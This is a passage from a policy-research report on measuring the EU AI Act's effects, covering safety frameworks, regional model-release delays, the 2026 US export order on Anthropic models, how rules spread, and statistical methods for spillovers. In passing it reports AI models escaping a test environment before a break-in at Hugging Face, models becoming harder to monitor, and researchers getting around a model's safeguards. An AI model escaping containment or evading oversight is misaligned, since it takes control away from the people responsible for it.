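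The objection is strong for chemical and biological weapons. It is much weaker for manipulation, which OpenAI had removed from its voluntary policy and Anthropic still leaves out of its own. The objection also assumes that companies would have kept their early promises, and Anthropic has already loosened an important one. Its earlier policy committed it to reducing the risks from its models to acceptable levels whatever its competitors did. In February 2026 it replaced this commitment with plans for itself and more ambitious recommendations for the whole industry. It wrote that it "cannot commit to following" those recommendations alone. It reasoned that if careful developers paused while others carried on, the least careful would set the pace.

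The Code still contains a promise roughly like the one Anthropic withdrew. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Risk Governance* (2025), signatories must base decisions about developing and releasing models on whether the systemic risks are acceptable. If that promise ever stops Anthropic from releasing a model that its voluntary policy would have allowed, the Code will have had a large effect, probably worldwide. Comparing the company's 2023 and 2026 documents would not reveal that effect, because both contain such a promise. However, the promise may be less firm than it sounds, because the Code leaves companies considerable room to decide which risks are acceptable.

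### Whether practice matches the text

In its May 2026 framework, OpenAI states that models run in isolated environments "with restricted egress by default", meaning limited outside connections. The July break-in at Hugging Face happened after OpenAI's models escaped a test environment. The barriers may have existed and failed, so the escape doesn't prove that the statement was false. But someone reading the framework in June could not have known how strong the barriers were.

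The public documents are also incomplete. OpenAI's is a summary for EU purposes, and the fuller version for the AI Office could describe procedures that apply only in Europe. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026) reports that the documents OpenAI and Anthropic volunteered about the summer's incidents were insufficient even for the AI Office, which sent both companies formal requests for information about their security, outside evaluations and monitoring.

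In November the Commission asked for more information, including how many incidents had happened, where the EU was affected, and how the companies had changed their risk assessment, security and safety practices in response, according to a report relayed in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026). It also asked about reports that new models are harder to monitor. By early December the Commission was still assessing the replies, and formal investigations could open that month or in January, according to *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026).

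The replies could be far more useful to an evaluator than the frameworks. A dated list of changes would show what the companies did after the summer, and perhaps whether they rebuilt a test environment for everyone or added a check only for European customers. But it wouldn't show that the AI Act caused the changes, since the public embarrassment alone could have caused them.

Legal experts also dispute whether the Act covers these incidents, since they happened during testing and the Act exempts research. SB 53, by contrast, explicitly requires large developers to address catastrophic risks from using their models internally, including the risk that models circumvent oversight. OpenAI's framework has a similarly worded clause. If the experts who doubt that the Act applies are right, California's law may be a likelier cause than the EU's of any improvement in how developers contain models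 during tests.

The replies would also be the companies' own accounts. In an open letter summarised by Uuk, the Future Society and other groups urge the EU to build the capacity to check what developers declare, including their evaluation results. The Commission could ask whether each change applies to users outside Europe, but the reported questions do not include this, and a regulator responsible for Europeans has little reason to ask.

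## What differs by region: delayed and withheld AI releases

Developers don't always offer the same products everywhere at the same time, even when they describe one set of safety procedures for everyone. Their release records are the strongest evidence that they treat jurisdictions differently. Outsiders can also check these records more easily than a promise in a safety framework, because anyone in Paris can see whether a product works there.

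*Delays to Frontier AI in the EU and UK*, a 2026 study by the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), a research organisation, covers 375 language model releases by Meta, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic from June 2018 to May 2026. GovAI compared each model's availability in the EU and the UK with its availability in the US, then used public sources to judge the most likely reason for each delay or non-release.

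### Eight years of model releases

The four companies delayed or withheld at least 11 percent of their releases in the EU and 7 percent in the UK. Meta had the highest rates, at about 26 percent in the EU and 15 percent in the UK. These figures give every release the same weight, so a minor model released a week late counts as much as a leading model never released there.

Judging by the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one scale, Europeans rarely had to wait for the best model. The UK never did, and the EU did once, when Claude 3 Opus reached Anthropic's web app there 71 days later than in the US. Even then, Anthropic delayed only the web app. European software companies could buy access to the model through Anthropic's API, the interface for building products on a model, from the same day as American ones.

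Delays became less common over time, and GovAI found none in the EU or the UK among models publicly released in the first five months of 2026. GovAI suggests that the companies became more commercial and better at compliance, and that regulators clarified how data protection law applies to language models.

The gap could also have closed because developers started preparing for European law before launching anywhere. Suppose a developer needs three weeks to do the paperwork the EU requires. If it launches in the US before starting the paperwork, the EU's delay is three weeks. If it finishes the paperwork and then launches everywhere, the measured delay is zero, but the rule now delays the US launch too. The pass-through share s has gone from zero to one. GovAI measures delays relative to the US, so its figures would look the same if the rule had stopped delaying releases.

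GovAI found no strong evidence that the AI Act had delayed or blocked any model. However, the Act's duties for general-purpose models applied for only the last ten months of the study, and the Commission could not yet impose fines. Figueiredo (2026) reports in *GDPR — not AI Act — delayed release of frontier AI in Europe* that the researchers warned enforcement could create barriers later. Both before and after enforcement begins, a comparison with the US would miss any delay that was equally long in both places.

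### How sure the causes are

GovAI identified 68 delays and non-releases. Eleven percent of 375 releases is about 41 and 7 percent is about 26, for a total of about 67, so GovAI probably counted a model twice if it was missing from both the EU and the UK. It considered regulation the main cause in 56 of the 68 cases. In nine others, the main cause was something else, such as a shortage of computing power, missing language support or an unfinished product.

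Data protection law was the main regulatory barrier, particularly where companies wanted to train on personal data. Models that handle images, audio or live video faced more trouble than text models. OpenAI's video generator Sora, for example, launched in late 2024 and was still unavailable in the EU and the UK in January 2025 (Fortune, 2025).

GovAI calls its judgements about causes tentative, and regulation may have been the main cause of a delay without being the only one. Public sources often rely on the company's own statements, and a company would rather blame the law than admit it wasn't ready. Space War reported that in 2024 Meta said it would withhold a multimodal Llama model from the EU because of "the unpredictable nature of the European regulatory environment". *EU AI Rules Delay Tech Rollouts* (Jackson, 2025) reports that two civil society groups, BEUC and noyb, disagree with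 the industry's account and argue that developers should make products that respect their customers' safety and privacy.

The finding that regulation caused most delays is fairly robust to such errors. GovAI would have to be wrong about 22 of the 56 cases before regulation's share fell to half. But the errors might not be independent, because Meta delayed or withheld releases more often than the other companies. If Meta's public explanations were misleading, GovAI could have misjudged many cases at once.

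The UK provides a partial check because missing language support can hardly explain why an American model arrives late there, and its data protection law is broadly similar to the EU's. GovAI attributes the EU's higher rate to more aggressive enforcement and slower clarification of the rules. If that is right, the four-point gap between the EU and the UK mostly reflects how regulators applied the law. Because both places have similar laws, the gap would be a poor estimate of the effect of the law itself.

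The gap may also understate the difference in enforcement. A company that plans one launch for all of Europe might hold a model back from the UK because of trouble with EU regulators. Some of the UK's 7 percent would then be spillover from the EU.

### Apple's Siri AI and the question of blame

Competition law can also keep an AI product out of the EU. In June 2026 Apple announced Siri AI, a new version of its assistant, and said EU users would not get it on iPhones or iPads that autumn. In *Due to DMA, Siri AI delayed in EU for iOS 27* (2026), Apple blames the Digital Markets Act (DMA), a competition law meant to stop the largest technology platforms from shutting out rivals. Apple says the EU's reading of the law would force it to give competing assistants almost unlimited access to a user's device. It offered to launch Siri AI in the EU while spending 18 months phasing in a safer way for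 rivals to connect, but says the Commission refused.

The Commission disputes this account. Its spokesman Thomas Regnier said that "absolutely nothing in the DMA prohibits Apple from introducing new products" in the EU, according to the San Mateo Daily Journal. Pixel Envy's *Siri A.I. Will Not Be Available on E.U. iPhones and iPads* quotes Regnier as saying that Apple had been unable to develop solutions that met the EU's standards.

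Both sides could be right, because they are arguing about who is to blame. An evaluator instead needs to know whether Apple would have launched Siri AI on European iPhones without the DMA. It very probably would have, since it planned to offer Siri AI in Europe on Macs and its Vision Pro headset. A general reluctance to launch in Europe, or a problem with European languages, would have affected those devices too. The DMA can therefore be the cause of the delay even if it doesn't forbid the launch and Apple could have done more to comply.

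A researcher who attributed every AI product missing from Europe in late 2026 to the AI Act would overstate the effect of AI safety rules. The count would include Siri AI, which a different law kept out for reasons unrelated to dangerous models.

### The American export order of June 2026

The strictest restriction on European access in 2026 came from the United States. On 9 June Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 for general use and Claude Mythos 5, which has the same underlying model but fewer safeguards, to a small group of trusted partners working on cyber defence. On 12 June the US Commerce Department used export controls to bar Anthropic from giving foreigners either model, as Kahn (2026) reports in *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models*. The order also covered foreign nationals inside the US, including Anthropic employees, according to the company's *Statement on the US government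 directive to suspend access* (2026).

The order did not bar Americans from using the models, but they lost access too. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the company had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone. In the earlier cost comparison, this made D, the cost of maintaining two versions, effectively infinite that evening.

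When Fable 5 returned on 1 July, Americans and foreigners had both been without it for about 19 days. In this real case s equals one, so a difference-in-differences comparison of the two groups would estimate the order's effect as zero, even though Anthropic had withdrawn a model it said it had deployed to hundreds of millions of people.

Comparing Friday with Saturday reliably shows what the order did, because the model worked on Friday afternoon and was unavailable by midnight. A safety rule that makes developers test more carefully over a year or two has no such obvious before and after.

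Anthropic could split access by country once it had few enough customers to check by hand, which would be impossible with hundreds of millions of accounts. On 26 June the government approved the return of Mythos 5 to a set of American organisations (Euronews, *Anthropic cleared to restore Mythos 5 access to certain US organisations*, 2026). Those organisations got it back while Anthropic was still discussing access for foreign partners with the government.

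Splitting users by nationality may be easier next time. In *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, the law firm Greenberg Traurig wrote that developers need to consider whether they should have internal controls for checking users' nationality. A developer with such controls could obey a similar order without cutting off Americans. The order would then produce a large difference in access between Americans and non-Americans, where it produced none in June 2026, only because the company had better identity checks.

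By contrast, the safeguard that resulted from the episode applied to all users. The government had acted after learning that researchers at Amazon could get around Fable 5's safeguards and make it identify software vulnerabilities. Anthropic disputed that this was dangerous, since its tests showed that weaker models could find the same flaws. It still trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that screens requests, which blocks the reported technique in over 99 percent of cases but also flags more harmless coding requests. When Fable 5 returned, a programmer in São Paulo got both the protection and the extra false alarms, although the pressure had come from Washington.

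Sobhan (2026) reports in *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick attached conditions to lifting the controls. Anthropic agreed to look for security risks, report malicious activity to the US government and cooperate on protocols for the affected models and future ones. Lutnick kept the option of reimposing the controls. OpenAI had meanwhile limited its GPT-5.6 model to vetted partners at the government's request and delayed the public launch.

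These events complicate any study of the AI Act's enforcement, which began on 2 August. A researcher who compares European access to frontier models in the spring and autumn of 2026 will also measure the effects of American national security policy. GovAI thinks this policy may now be a greater barrier to European access than regulation is.

### Europe's wait for Mythos 5

Mythos 5 took much longer to reach the EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA. The Commission confirmed on 10 September that ENISA was testing the model, three months after selected partners had received it, according to Euronews' *The EU got access to Anthropic's most powerful model, three months later* (2026). Anthropic had promised access in June, and the two sides had negotiated for months over how far ENISA could use the model, Nieuws.nl reported in *EU-cyberwaakhond test Anthropic’s Mythos 5 AI* (2026). ENISA still had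 no access to the newer Mythos 5.1.

The export controls lasted less than three weeks, so they alone explain only a small part of the wait. Anthropic was still coordinating with the US government over foreign partners when the controls ended, which may explain some of the remaining time. The negotiations with Brussels probably explain much of it.

ENISA received OpenAI's latest models, including GPT-6 Astra, before it got access to Anthropic's Mythos, according to The New Indian Express' *EU's cybersecurity agency tests Mythos AI model after Anthropic grants access* (2026). European law is unlikely to explain the difference, because the agency and the laws were the same in both cases. The difference probably comes from the companies, or from how the American government treated each of them.

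GovAI's finding of no delays in early 2026 covers only models released to the public, so it does not capture waits like ENISA's. In the same months, companies offered several models, including an earlier version of Mythos and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 Cyber, only to selected organisations. A country's access to such models depends on which of its organisations the developer approves, so public launch dates can be the same across countries while access to the most dangerous capabilities is uneven.

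### What researchers can learn from the differences

A late launch lets researchers study what people do with a product. If a coding assistant reaches the US two months before the EU, they can compare programmers' output in the two places during those months. They can study harms to users in the same way. If a developer withholds a voice feature from Europe and some American users become emotionally dependent on it, Europeans are a reasonable comparison group, because the harm comes from using the feature and few Europeans can use it.

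Even then, Europeans are rarely without AI altogether. During the 71 days when the Claude 3 Opus web app was unavailable in Europe, they could use rival chatbots or European products built on the Claude API. A comparison would have measured the benefit of that app over the next best option, which is smaller than the benefit of having a chatbot at all. Some people also get around regional blocks by hiding their location. If a fifth of Europeans did so and got the same benefit as Americans, the comparison would miss a fifth of the app's effect.

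Companies also vary users' legal rights by region. *A Longitudinal Measurement of Privacy Policy Evolution for Large Language Models* (2025) describes three ways they do this: OpenAI has a separate privacy policy for Europe, Anthropic's policy has a section for residents of Brazil, and Meta publishes separate AI terms for the UK. Researchers could use these differences to study whether people with stronger rights over their data exercise those rights. They would still need to check whether the company handles the data differently, since a separate document may describe a practice that is the same everywhere.

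We can learn much less from regional differences about the danger from the model itself, because a model usually goes through one set of tests for every market. Before Fable 5 launched, the US government, the UK's AI Security Institute and private testers helped Anthropic attack its safeguards for thousands of hours. If a European rule had doubled that testing, we could not have measured the benefit by comparing launch dates across regions.

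Withholding a model from a region does little to protect people there from its misuse elsewhere. Suppose criminals would use a new model for 200 attacks on European companies in its first months, 20 of them launched from inside the EU. Withholding the model from the EU would prevent at most those 20, and European companies would still suffer at least 180. *From Turing to Tomorrow* makes a similar point about the UK, where overly strict rules might deny people the benefits of AI without much reducing the global risk. Some dangers don't depend on a model's release. The break-in at Hugging Face, for example, began in a test environment.

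A delay could reveal something about safety if a European rule made the developer find and fix a fault before launching in the EU. Americans would use the faulty version in the meantime, and researchers could count the incidents it caused. The comparison would end once the developer gave Americans the fix too, possibly within days. The delay would also have to be caused by safety work, and most of the delays GovAI found concerned personal data.

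## How rules reach companies and governments they do not bind

A company that sells nothing in Europe can still use the AI Act as a checklist for its own policies, and a parliament on another continent can borrow the Act's definitions. Either could contaminate a comparison group, because the company or country would be counted as untreated even though the Act had influenced it. Most of the evidence of this influence on companies comes from what they write about themselves.

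Thomson Reuters Foundation and UNESCO's *Responsible AI in practice* (2026) covers 2,972 companies in 11 sectors. A language model filled in a questionnaire from the companies' annual reports, policies and web pages, answering only where the text was explicit. Analysts spot-checked at least 10 percent of the sample, and companies could correct their entries. Thirteen percent of the companies said they followed a formal framework for governing AI, and 53 percent of those cited the AI Act. Hajdari's *How the EU AI Act is reshaping company rules* reports a further analysis by the Foundation, which puts the sample at 2,973 companies and finds that 47 percent of those citing the Act have their headquarters outside the EU.

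These percentages sound large, but each one applies to a smaller group than the last:

2,973 × 0.13 × 0.53 × 0.47 ≈ 96.

About 96 foreign companies, or 3 percent of the sample, cite the Act. *Responsible AI in practice* also gives the share of companies with a framework as 28.7 percent in one place, which would more than double the result. That figure is almost certainly a mistake, because the same page puts the share without a framework at nearly nine in ten.

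Hajdari also gives regional shares, from which we can estimate how common it is to cite the Act in each place.

| Headquarters | Companies in the sample | Citing the Act | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU | At most 676 | About 109 | At least 16% |
| North America | 600 | About 38 | 6% |
| Asia | 1,279 | About 27 | 2% |

We know the counterfactual for citations, because no company could cite the Act if it didn't exist. About 4 percent of all companies outside the EU cite it, against at least 16 percent inside, so the pass-through share s is at most about 0.26. But this share covers only mentions of the Act, and a researcher studying safety needs the pass-through share for what companies do. The sample also represents frontier developers poorly, since nearly a third of the companies are in energy, utilities or materials.

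### Whether the foreign companies have a legal duty

A foreign company comes under the EU AI Act if people in the EU use the output of its AI system, as Loyens & Loeff's *Artificial intelligence* explains. Hajdari's article makes the same point later on, but it opens with the claim that nearly half of the companies citing the Act have no legal obligation to follow it. The data behind that claim record where each company has its headquarters, so they don't show which companies the Act binds. The article also describes Microsoft, Google, OpenAI and xAI as voluntarily aligning with parts of the EU Code of Practice, although the Act binds all four.

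Many of the 96 companies from outside the EU that cite the Act probably have customers in the EU. Hajdari attributes the North American citations largely to technology and healthcare companies with significant EU business, and about a quarter of the 96 are from European countries outside the EU, such as the UK, Switzerland and Norway. If four in five of the 96 have EU customers, about 19 companies, or 0.6 percent of the sample, cite the Act without any duty to follow it.

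Only 23.6 percent of the companies with a framework name more than one, so at least 55 percent of those citing the Act name no other. These companies may simply be listing a law that binds them.

Some of these duties do not apply yet. The Act's bans and its rule on AI literacy have applied since February 2025, but Loyens & Loeff expect most of its obligations to apply only in 2027 or 2028. A Canadian bank that uses AI to screen European loan applicants might already cite the Act because it will have to comply later. An evaluator should count that bank as a treated company that prepared early.

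Citing the Act is also much easier than following it. Thomson Reuters Foundation and UNESCO found that, across the whole sample, 12.4 percent of companies report having a policy to ensure human oversight of their AI systems, 7 percent report assessing the effects of AI on human rights, and 2.7 percent report keeping a formal register of their AI models. Some companies may do these things without reporting them. Even among the companies most engaged with the Act, fewer than one in four assess whether their AI could harm employees' rights, according to Hajdari.

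Foreign companies that cite the Act do better than EU companies on some basics, such as having an AI plan and board oversight. This may be due to their size rather than the Act, since foreign companies that cite European law are probably large and international, and large companies across the sample are nearly twice as likely as small ones to have an AI strategy. Because this was the survey's pilot year, it has no earlier results to show whether any company changed its practice after the Act.

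*Is the EU AI Act reviving the Brussels Effect?*, an opinion piece in The Brussels Times, treats the same data as growing evidence of the Act's influence abroad, but concedes that influence is not the same as impact. The data support the weaker claim that, among companies that name a framework, the AI Act is the one named most often.

### How norms move between developers

A practice can spread among AI developers through standards, industry bodies, promises to governments, suppliers, staff or imitation. To count this as spillover from the AI Act, an evaluator has to show that the practice spread and that the Act caused the spread. Decent evidence shows that practices spread, but very little shows that the Act was a cause.

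Two shared standards are widely used. ISO/IEC 42001, published in December 2023, sets out how an organisation should assign responsibility for AI, assess its risks and review its own performance. Outside auditors can certify that a company meets the standard, and Anthropic announced its certificate in January 2025. The AI Risk Management Framework, which the American standards agency NIST published in January 2023, is voluntary guidance. Among companies with a framework in the Foundation's data, about 46 (12 percent) cite NIST's and about 39 (10 percent) cite ISO/IEC standards.

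Neither standard came from the AI Act, so a Korean company that adopts ISO/IEC 42001 to please American customers still counts as unaffected by the EU. The Act could still influence later standards. *Brussels effect or experimentalism?* (Crum, 2025) notes that the European bodies writing standards for high-risk AI coordinate their work in global networks. European requirements could enter an international standard that way, and American or Asian requirements could enter the European one.

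Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, in July 2023, and Amazon and Meta joined the next year. In March 2025 its members agreed to share information about vulnerabilities, threats and worrying capabilities in their models, so a channel for spillovers exists. If Google built a better test for manipulation because of the EU Code, Meta might learn of it through the Forum without having signed the Code. But the Act already binds all six companies, so this would be a spillover among treated companies. It would not affect a comparison group of developers that stay out of Europe.

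At the 2024 Seoul summit, companies promised to publish safety frameworks. The first 16 signatories included Naver of South Korea, G42 of the United Arab Emirates and Zhipu AI of China. By March 2025, METR had counted 12 companies with published policies of this kind. Seoul is probably the best-documented case of a norm reaching developers outside the EU and the United States, but the norm came from the summit and the companies' earlier policies, so it would be a mistake to credit Naver's framework to the EU. If the summit led OpenAI and Naver to make the same change, that change would cancel out in a comparison of the two, along with the rest of their shared trend.

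Rules probably also reach companies through their suppliers. Almada and Radu (2024) point out in *The Brussels Side-Effect* that most AI companies build on components or whole models from a few large providers. A start-up in São Paulo that builds on an OpenAI model uses the same weights, so it inherits any changes OpenAI made to them for the EU, perhaps without knowing it. A local company with no European customers may therefore be a worse comparison than it looks, and an evaluator should check whose model it uses.

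It is much harder to show that staff carry norms from one developer to another. People do move. Former OpenAI employees founded Anthropic in 2021, and Jan Leike, who had led OpenAI's work on controlling very capable systems, joined Anthropic in 2024. An engineer who had prepared OpenAI's documents for Brussels could plausibly bring those habits to a company outside the Act's reach, but nobody seems to have traced a particular safety practice from one developer to another through a hire.

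Developers also read each other's frameworks, and they may copy weaker precautions as well as stronger ones. In its 2025 Preparedness Framework, for example, OpenAI reserved the right to adjust its requirements if a rival released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. If a strict rule kept one developer from weakening its safeguards, a rival outside the rule might feel less pressure to weaken its own. That would be a benefit of the rule, but the rival's published policy would not change.

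### Which governments copied the Act

Privacy law led many people to expect governments to copy the AI Act. CEPA, a policy institute that studies relations between Europe and the United States, found that few had. Peru has two AI laws that resemble the EU's, although analysts doubt it can enforce them. Norway is taking the Act into its own law. Canada and Brazil were drafting similar laws. The UK, Australia, New Zealand, Switzerland, Singapore and Japan had chosen lighter approaches. Privacy Laws & Business' *EU AI Act* adds Chile, describing its legislators as emulating the Act to a significant extent, so the number of copies depends partly on how closely a law must resemble the Act to qualify as one.

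CEPA's account of Canada was too optimistic. Canada's proposed Artificial Intelligence and Data Act lapsed in January 2025 when the prime minister suspended Parliament, and that June the new government's AI minister, Evan Solomon, said Canada would put less emphasis on regulation. In December 2024, Brazil's Senate passed a bill that sorts AI systems by risk, as the EU does, and sent it to the lower house, but industry had already weakened some of its rules on high-risk systems.

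South Korea's AI Basic Act, in force since 22 January 2026, borrows the EU's language of risk and transparency but requires less. Instead of undergoing heavy inspections before launch, developers of "high-impact" systems file a risk review with a ministry, and outside certification is optional. Fines are capped at 30 million won (about €21,000), and the government said it would wait at least a year before imposing any. Elsewhere in Asia, governments were still mostly writing plans in mid-2026. Japan consulted on a new AI Basic Plan and Thailand launched a strategy, according to Clifford Chance's *Tech Policy Unit Horizon Scanner* (2026).

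CEPA says governments held back because the Act is complicated, it ran ahead of international talks, and companies have to pay for much of their compliance before they launch anything. CEPA also thought that a single dramatic AI failure could make the Act attractive as a ready-made template. Several such failures occurred in the summer of 2026, including the break-in at Hugging Face. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112* (Uuk, 2026) summarises a New York Times report from that September, which found that the Act, once hailed as a blueprint, had become a cautionary tale. Fears about competitiveness had slowed the Act, and the AI Office's safety unit had only about 40 people. Finland, Norway and 20 other countries instead backed an international body to monitor AI safety.

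If governments really treat the Act as a warning, its spillover on them is negative, and comparisons will overstate its effect. Suppose that, without the Act, the EU and Canada would each have passed a modest law that raised the share of developers doing thorough tests from 40 to 50 percent. The EU passes a strict law instead and reaches 60 percent. Canada, put off by complaints from Europe, passes nothing and stays at 40. The strict law improved testing in the EU by 10 points over what would have happened otherwise, but difference-in-differences credits it with 20. (The real Canadian bill died in a domestic political crisis, so it is not an example of this.)

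### What spreads when a law does

Almada and Radu worry more about what would spread with the Act than about whether it will spread. They argue that the EU has no general power to legislate on fundamental rights, so it based the Act mainly on its power to regulate the single market and borrowed the methods of product safety law. Those methods treat a risk as the probability of a harm multiplied by its severity. This works reasonably well for a faulty machine, but badly for discrimination that builds up through thousands of small decisions and for values that engineers can't easily turn into technical requirements.

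A company anywhere might conclude that meeting the AI Act's technical standards is enough and give less attention to harms the standards don't cover. Most governments could write stronger protections than the EU, because they don't share its legal limits. But some lack technical staff, and Almada and Radu expect that those governments may copy the Act's weaknesses along with its strengths.

Almada and Radu predicted harm in February 2024 but did not measure it. CEPA's findings suggest that governments, at least, have copied the Act less than Almada and Radu feared. Their argument still matters for evaluation, because the same spillover could help one outcome and hurt another. If a country copied the Act instead of passing a stronger law on discrimination, the spillover s could be positive for product safety and negative for rights.

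Almada and Radu also describe a form of influence that researchers would miss if they looked only for copied laws. The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation with 46 members, negotiated its own treaty on AI, and from 2022 the European Commission pressed for a text compatible with the Act. Switzerland, which rejected the Act's approach, plans to implement that treaty by amending its existing laws. A researcher who chose Switzerland as an untreated country because it rejected that approach would still be using a country whose rules the EU helped to shape. Almada and Radu don't count such negotiation as a Brussels effect, but it contaminates a comparison group all the same.

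Crum doubts that one government sets the rules for the others. He prefers the theory of experimentalist governance, in which governments facing the same uncertain problem try different rules, watch each other's results and copy selectively. The Act fits this theory because much of it sets procedures and leaves the details to standards and codes that Brussels can revise. South Korea fits too, because it borrowed the Act's vocabulary but imposed lighter duties. Crum also argues that AI applications will be easy to vary by country, which is reasonable for a car's software but much less so for a frontier model's weights.

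If Crum is right, the EU and other countries influence each other, so an evaluator can't treat the EU's rules as independent of what other countries do. According to the New York Times report that Uuk summarises, the Commission had yet to decide whether to regulate AI more strictly, partly because of the possible drawbacks if other countries didn't follow. The strictness of the EU's rules, which are the treatment being evaluated, would then depend on what the comparison countries do.

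### Galton's problem

Anthropologists faced a version of this problem in the 1880s. Edward Tylor compared marriage customs in about 350 societies and counted how often certain customs occurred together, hoping to show that one led to another. When he presented the work, Francis Galton, who chaired the meeting, asked how many of the societies were independent. If several had taken both customs from a common source, Tylor had counted one case several times. The Anthropological Institute published the exchange in 1889, and researchers still call the objection Galton's problem.

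Suppose six countries pass AI laws and incidents fall in all six. If the laws had no effect and incidents were equally likely to rise or fall in each country, independently of the others, this would happen one time in 64. But if four of the countries copied the same law and use the same developers, so that their incidents always rise or fall together, there are only three independent cases, and the chance is one in eight.

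Copying can also make one law appear to have effects that another law caused. Governments that copy the EU's AI law may copy its cybersecurity law in the same year. If cyberattacks then fall in those countries, the AI law will seem to have worked in each of them, even if the cybersecurity law caused the whole decline.

Copying European rules distorts a comparison less when evaluators can see it. If Brazil passes a law modelled on the AI Act, a careful evaluator moves Brazil to the treated group and has one fewer comparison country. If a ministry adopts European rules informally, or companies change their behaviour while a bill is still pending, the country stays in the comparison group even though European rules have already influenced it.

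Political scientists who study policy diffusion, the spread of policies between governments, handle Galton's problem by making the borrowing part of the model. In 1990 Frances Stokes Berry and William Berry studied why American states adopted lotteries. They estimated each state's chance of adopting one in a given year from its own circumstances, such as its finances and the election calendar, and from the number of neighbouring states that already had one. In a simple form,

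log(p / (1 − p)) = a + bx + cn,

where p is the chance of adoption that year, x stands for the state's own circumstances, n is the number of neighbours with a lottery, and a, b and c are numbers that the researcher estimates. A positive c means that states were more likely to adopt a lottery once their neighbours had, and the Berrys found that they were. For AI laws, n would have to count trading partners or countries served by the same developers, since sharing a border matters little.

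A positive c doesn't prove copying, because governments may respond to the same event. ChatGPT's release in November 2022 led many of them to consider AI rules at about the same time. If a model left out the release, c would include some of that shared response as well as any copying.

Other researchers study pairs of governments to see whether one moves closer to the other's policy, and why. Craig Volden did this in 2006 for children's health insurance in the American states, and found that states were more likely to imitate programmes that had succeeded in insuring poor children. If governments treat AI laws the same way, the laws that work best will spread fastest, leaving fewer countries without them for comparison. The countries that remain will increasingly be those that expected little benefit from such a law.

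These methods need many governments and many years. Volden studied 50 states, while only a handful of jurisdictions have binding rules for frontier developers, and most of those rules are less than two years old. For now, researchers can learn more by comparing the laws clause by clause, as they can with New York's and California's. South Korea, like California and unlike the EU, applies its safety duties to models trained with at least 10²⁶ operations. President Biden's executive order of October 2023 had already used that threshold, so a common source is at least as likely as South Korea following California.

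## Statistical methods for contaminated comparison groups

Statisticians have several ways to estimate a policy's effect when the policy also reaches the comparison group. Most of these methods need either some units the policy didn't reach or an assumption that substitutes for them. Both are hard to find for frontier AI rules, because a few developers serve most countries with the same models.

### Keeping only unaffected units

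The simplest repair is to drop every comparison unit that the rule may have affected. Economists call the remaining units "pure donors". The original study of California's cigarette tax, for example, excluded 12 states whose own tobacco laws had changed. The method works if the researcher knows which units the policy did not affect, and if, without the policy, the treated unit would have followed the same trend as those units.

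The contaminated units are often the ones that most resemble the treated unit, so dropping them can leave a poor comparison. Cao and Dowd simulated this problem with one treated unit that had a true effect of 5, 13 comparison units that had a spillover of 3, and 37 unaffected units. When the 37 closely resembled the treated unit, using them alone gave a typical error of 1.1, and a standard test detected the effect in 99 percent of runs. When they differed most from it, the typical error was 3.8, and the test detected the effect in only 20 percent of runs.

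For an AI rule, a pure donor would be a country where the developers bound by the rule have hardly any customers, or a developer with no customers in the regulated market. Few large countries or developers fit this description, and those that do probably had different models and users even before the rule. With only one or two pure donors, a local event affecting one of them could be mistaken for an effect of the rule.

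### Modelling the spillover

Cao and Dowd's method keeps the contaminated units and estimates the spillover on each of them together with the rule's effect. The researcher uses data from before the rule to build a synthetic control for every unit, treated or not, which predicts that unit's outcome from the outcomes of the others. After the rule takes effect, actual outcomes differ from these predictions, and the researcher looks for the rule effect and spillovers that together best explain all the differences.

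Suppose one of three countries, North, adopts a rule. Before the rule, the best prediction of each country's incidents was the average of the other two. In the year after the rule, North has 9 fewer incidents than predicted, East has as many as predicted, and West has 9 more. The table shows two explanations that fit these numbers perfectly.

| | North | East | West |
|---|---|---|---|
| Incidents compared with the prediction | −9 | 0 | +9 |
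| Rule's effect if West is unaffected | −12 | −6 | 0 |
| Rule's effect if West gets half of East's spillover | −18 | −12 | −6 |

We can't tell from the data whether the rule prevented 12 incidents in North or 18. Adding the same number to all three effects moves each country and its prediction by the same amount, so the gaps between them don't change. The researcher needs outside information, such as that West is unaffected. Cao and Dowd offer a test of whether an assumed pattern of spillovers fits the data. Both patterns in the table would pass it, and Cao and Dowd warn that passing doesn't prove a pattern right.

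The method can work even when the rule affects every unit, but then the researcher has to assume how the spillover varies between units. In Cao and Dowd's example, the spillover shrinks with distance and equals b·exp(−dᵢ) for unit i, where dᵢ is the unit's distance from the treated unit and b is the only unknown. They apply this to the tobacco data only as an illustration, because they consider the assumption strong and debatable.

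Physical distance matters little for AI, so a researcher could instead use the share of a country's AI use that comes from developers the rule binds. This helps only if the share varies across countries, since the method fails when they all receive the same spillover.

### Degrees of exposure

Exposure mapping replaces the label "treated" or "untreated" with a level of exposure. Celli and colleagues define the exposure of unit i as

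Sᵢ = Σⱼ wᵢⱼDⱼ,

where Dⱼ is 1 if unit j is treated and 0 otherwise, and wᵢⱼ is how strongly unit j affects unit i. Comparing exposed but untreated units with units that have zero exposure gives the spillover. Comparing treated units with the same zero-exposure units gives the rule's effect.

Researchers usually have to assume the values of w. A common assumption, called partial interference, is that spillovers stay within groups such as villages. The Kenyan cash-transfer study relied on this assumption to count households in other villages as unaffected.

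Celli and colleagues simulated what happens when researchers assume the wrong map of spillovers. They treated 200 of 3,109 American counties and let the effect spill over into every county bordering a treated one. The true average effect across all counties was 0.77. A researcher who counted counties as exposed only if their centres were within 30 kilometres of a treated county's centre would have identified 102 of the 928 exposed counties and estimated an average effect of 0.36. With a 60-kilometre cutoff, the researcher would have identified 723 of them and estimated 0.65, but would also have labelled 190 unaffected counties as exposed and estimated the spillover itself less accurately than with the 30-kilometre cutoff.

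For frontier AI, the natural group is a developer and its customers. These groups overlap because most countries use products from several of the same developers. Developers also copy one another, so there may be no unit with zero exposure.

When every unit is exposed to a policy's spillover and the researcher knows by how much, a comparison can still show what direct treatment adds at a given level of exposure. If the EU and Brazil use the same models, comparing them shows what the AI Act's legal duty adds once the safeguards are in place, but not the Act's total effect.

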